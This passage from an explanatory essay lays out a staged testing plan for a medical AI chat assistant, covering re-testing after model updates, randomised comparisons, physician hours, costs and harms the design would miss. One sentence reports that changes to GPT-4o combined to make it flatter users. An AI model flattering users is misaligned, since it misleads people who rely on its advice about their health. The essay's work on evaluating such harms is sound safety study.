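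If each update may be 10% worse than the version before it, the sixth could be 77% worse than the version the company first tested. Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. In the simulations in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019), it occurred regularly when the approval rules did not limit the overall rate of errors. The company should therefore compare each new version with both the original and the previous version, and it could put that rule in a change control plan.

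Next, the company runs the 5,000 messages from the shadow deployment through the new model. Physicians need to read only the drafts whose advice has changed, perhaps 300.

It also has to repeat the supervised stage, because people may react differently to the new model's answers. This time it already has users, so it can get 4,000 conversations in a week by giving 4,000 of them the new model. It needs eight physicians on duty instead of two, but the total hours are the same. AMIE's base model also changed during the Boston study, after 50 conversations, because the original was too slow. Each model therefore had about 50 patients and no safety stops, so the true rate of safety stops could be as high as 6% for each.

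Instead of restarting the randomised stage, the company could compare the models for two weeks, with 15,000 users on each. That would be long enough to detect a rise of about 30% in the number of people who put off care, if 1.25% normally do so in that time. But only two or three people in each group would normally arrive late at hospital, so late arrivals would have to be more than five times as common with the new model for the company to have a good chance of noticing. A short comparison can therefore catch a new model that causes more of the common harms, but the company has to start the eight weeks again to show that rare harms are no more frequent.

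The company should avoid changing the model until the randomised stage is over, if it can. OpenAI changed the free model behind ChatGPT Health twice in 28 weeks, so an eight-week freeze would not be much of a burden. A small edit to the assistant's instructions might need retesting only on the simulated emergencies and the old messages. But the company should also test the final combination of edits, because OpenAI thinks several changes to GPT-4o that each looked beneficial may have combined to make it flatter users.

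### Time, cost and what the design would miss

| Stage | Weeks | Physician hours |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated emergencies | 6 | 700 |
| Shadow deployment | 4 | 170 |
| 1,000 supervised users | 6 | 1,510 |
| 30,000 users, 30,000 waiting | 12 | 900 |
| Total before general release | 28 | 3,280 |

Writing the simulated patients takes an hour each and accounts for most of the hours spent on simulated emergencies. The supervised stage begins with a week with 50 users, followed by a week's pause and then the full four weeks. The randomised stage allows four weeks for the last hospital records to come in, and 400 hours for physicians to judge possible late arrivals at hospital without knowing which group each person was in.

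The total is a little under two years' work for one physician, which would cost about $660,000 at $200 an hour. Engineers, nurses to phone the supervised users, and access to hospital data would cost extra. The new model would add about 1,500 hours and three weeks of re-testing, as well as the restart. After general release, reading 1,000 conversations a week would occupy about five physicians full-time.

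Some of this could be cheaper. At Hippocratic AI, Mukherjee and colleagues had nurses assess flagged conversations and sent only complex cases to physicians. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) suggests using fewer human reviews for the kinds of judgement where an AI grader already predicts people's ratings well.

The delay would be modest. The staged release takes 28 weeks, but only 18 of them come after the first user gets access. OpenAI took 28 weeks to go from its first ChatGPT Health users to its wide release.

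The design would still miss some harms and detect others late. If the assistant made late arrivals 50% more common, the weekly test on 30,000 users would have about an even chance of detecting the increase. The comparison during general release would almost certainly detect it, but only after about 330 extra people among the first million had reached hospital too late. A harm to one user in 100,000 would have a 26% chance of occurring at least once among the 30,000. Among the first million, it would add ten cases to the 667 late arrivals expected anyway, so nobody would notice it unless the injury was as unusual as bromide poisoning.

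Eight weeks is also too short to reveal slow harms such as a missed cancer. By the time a doctor found the cancer, the people who waited would probably have the assistant too.

The comparison would also miss harm to anyone other than the user. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, 11% of Nigerian women's health conversations were about a child or another dependent. If the assistant told a mother that her baby's fever could wait and the baby later went to hospital, the visit would appear in the baby's records, which the company had not connected.
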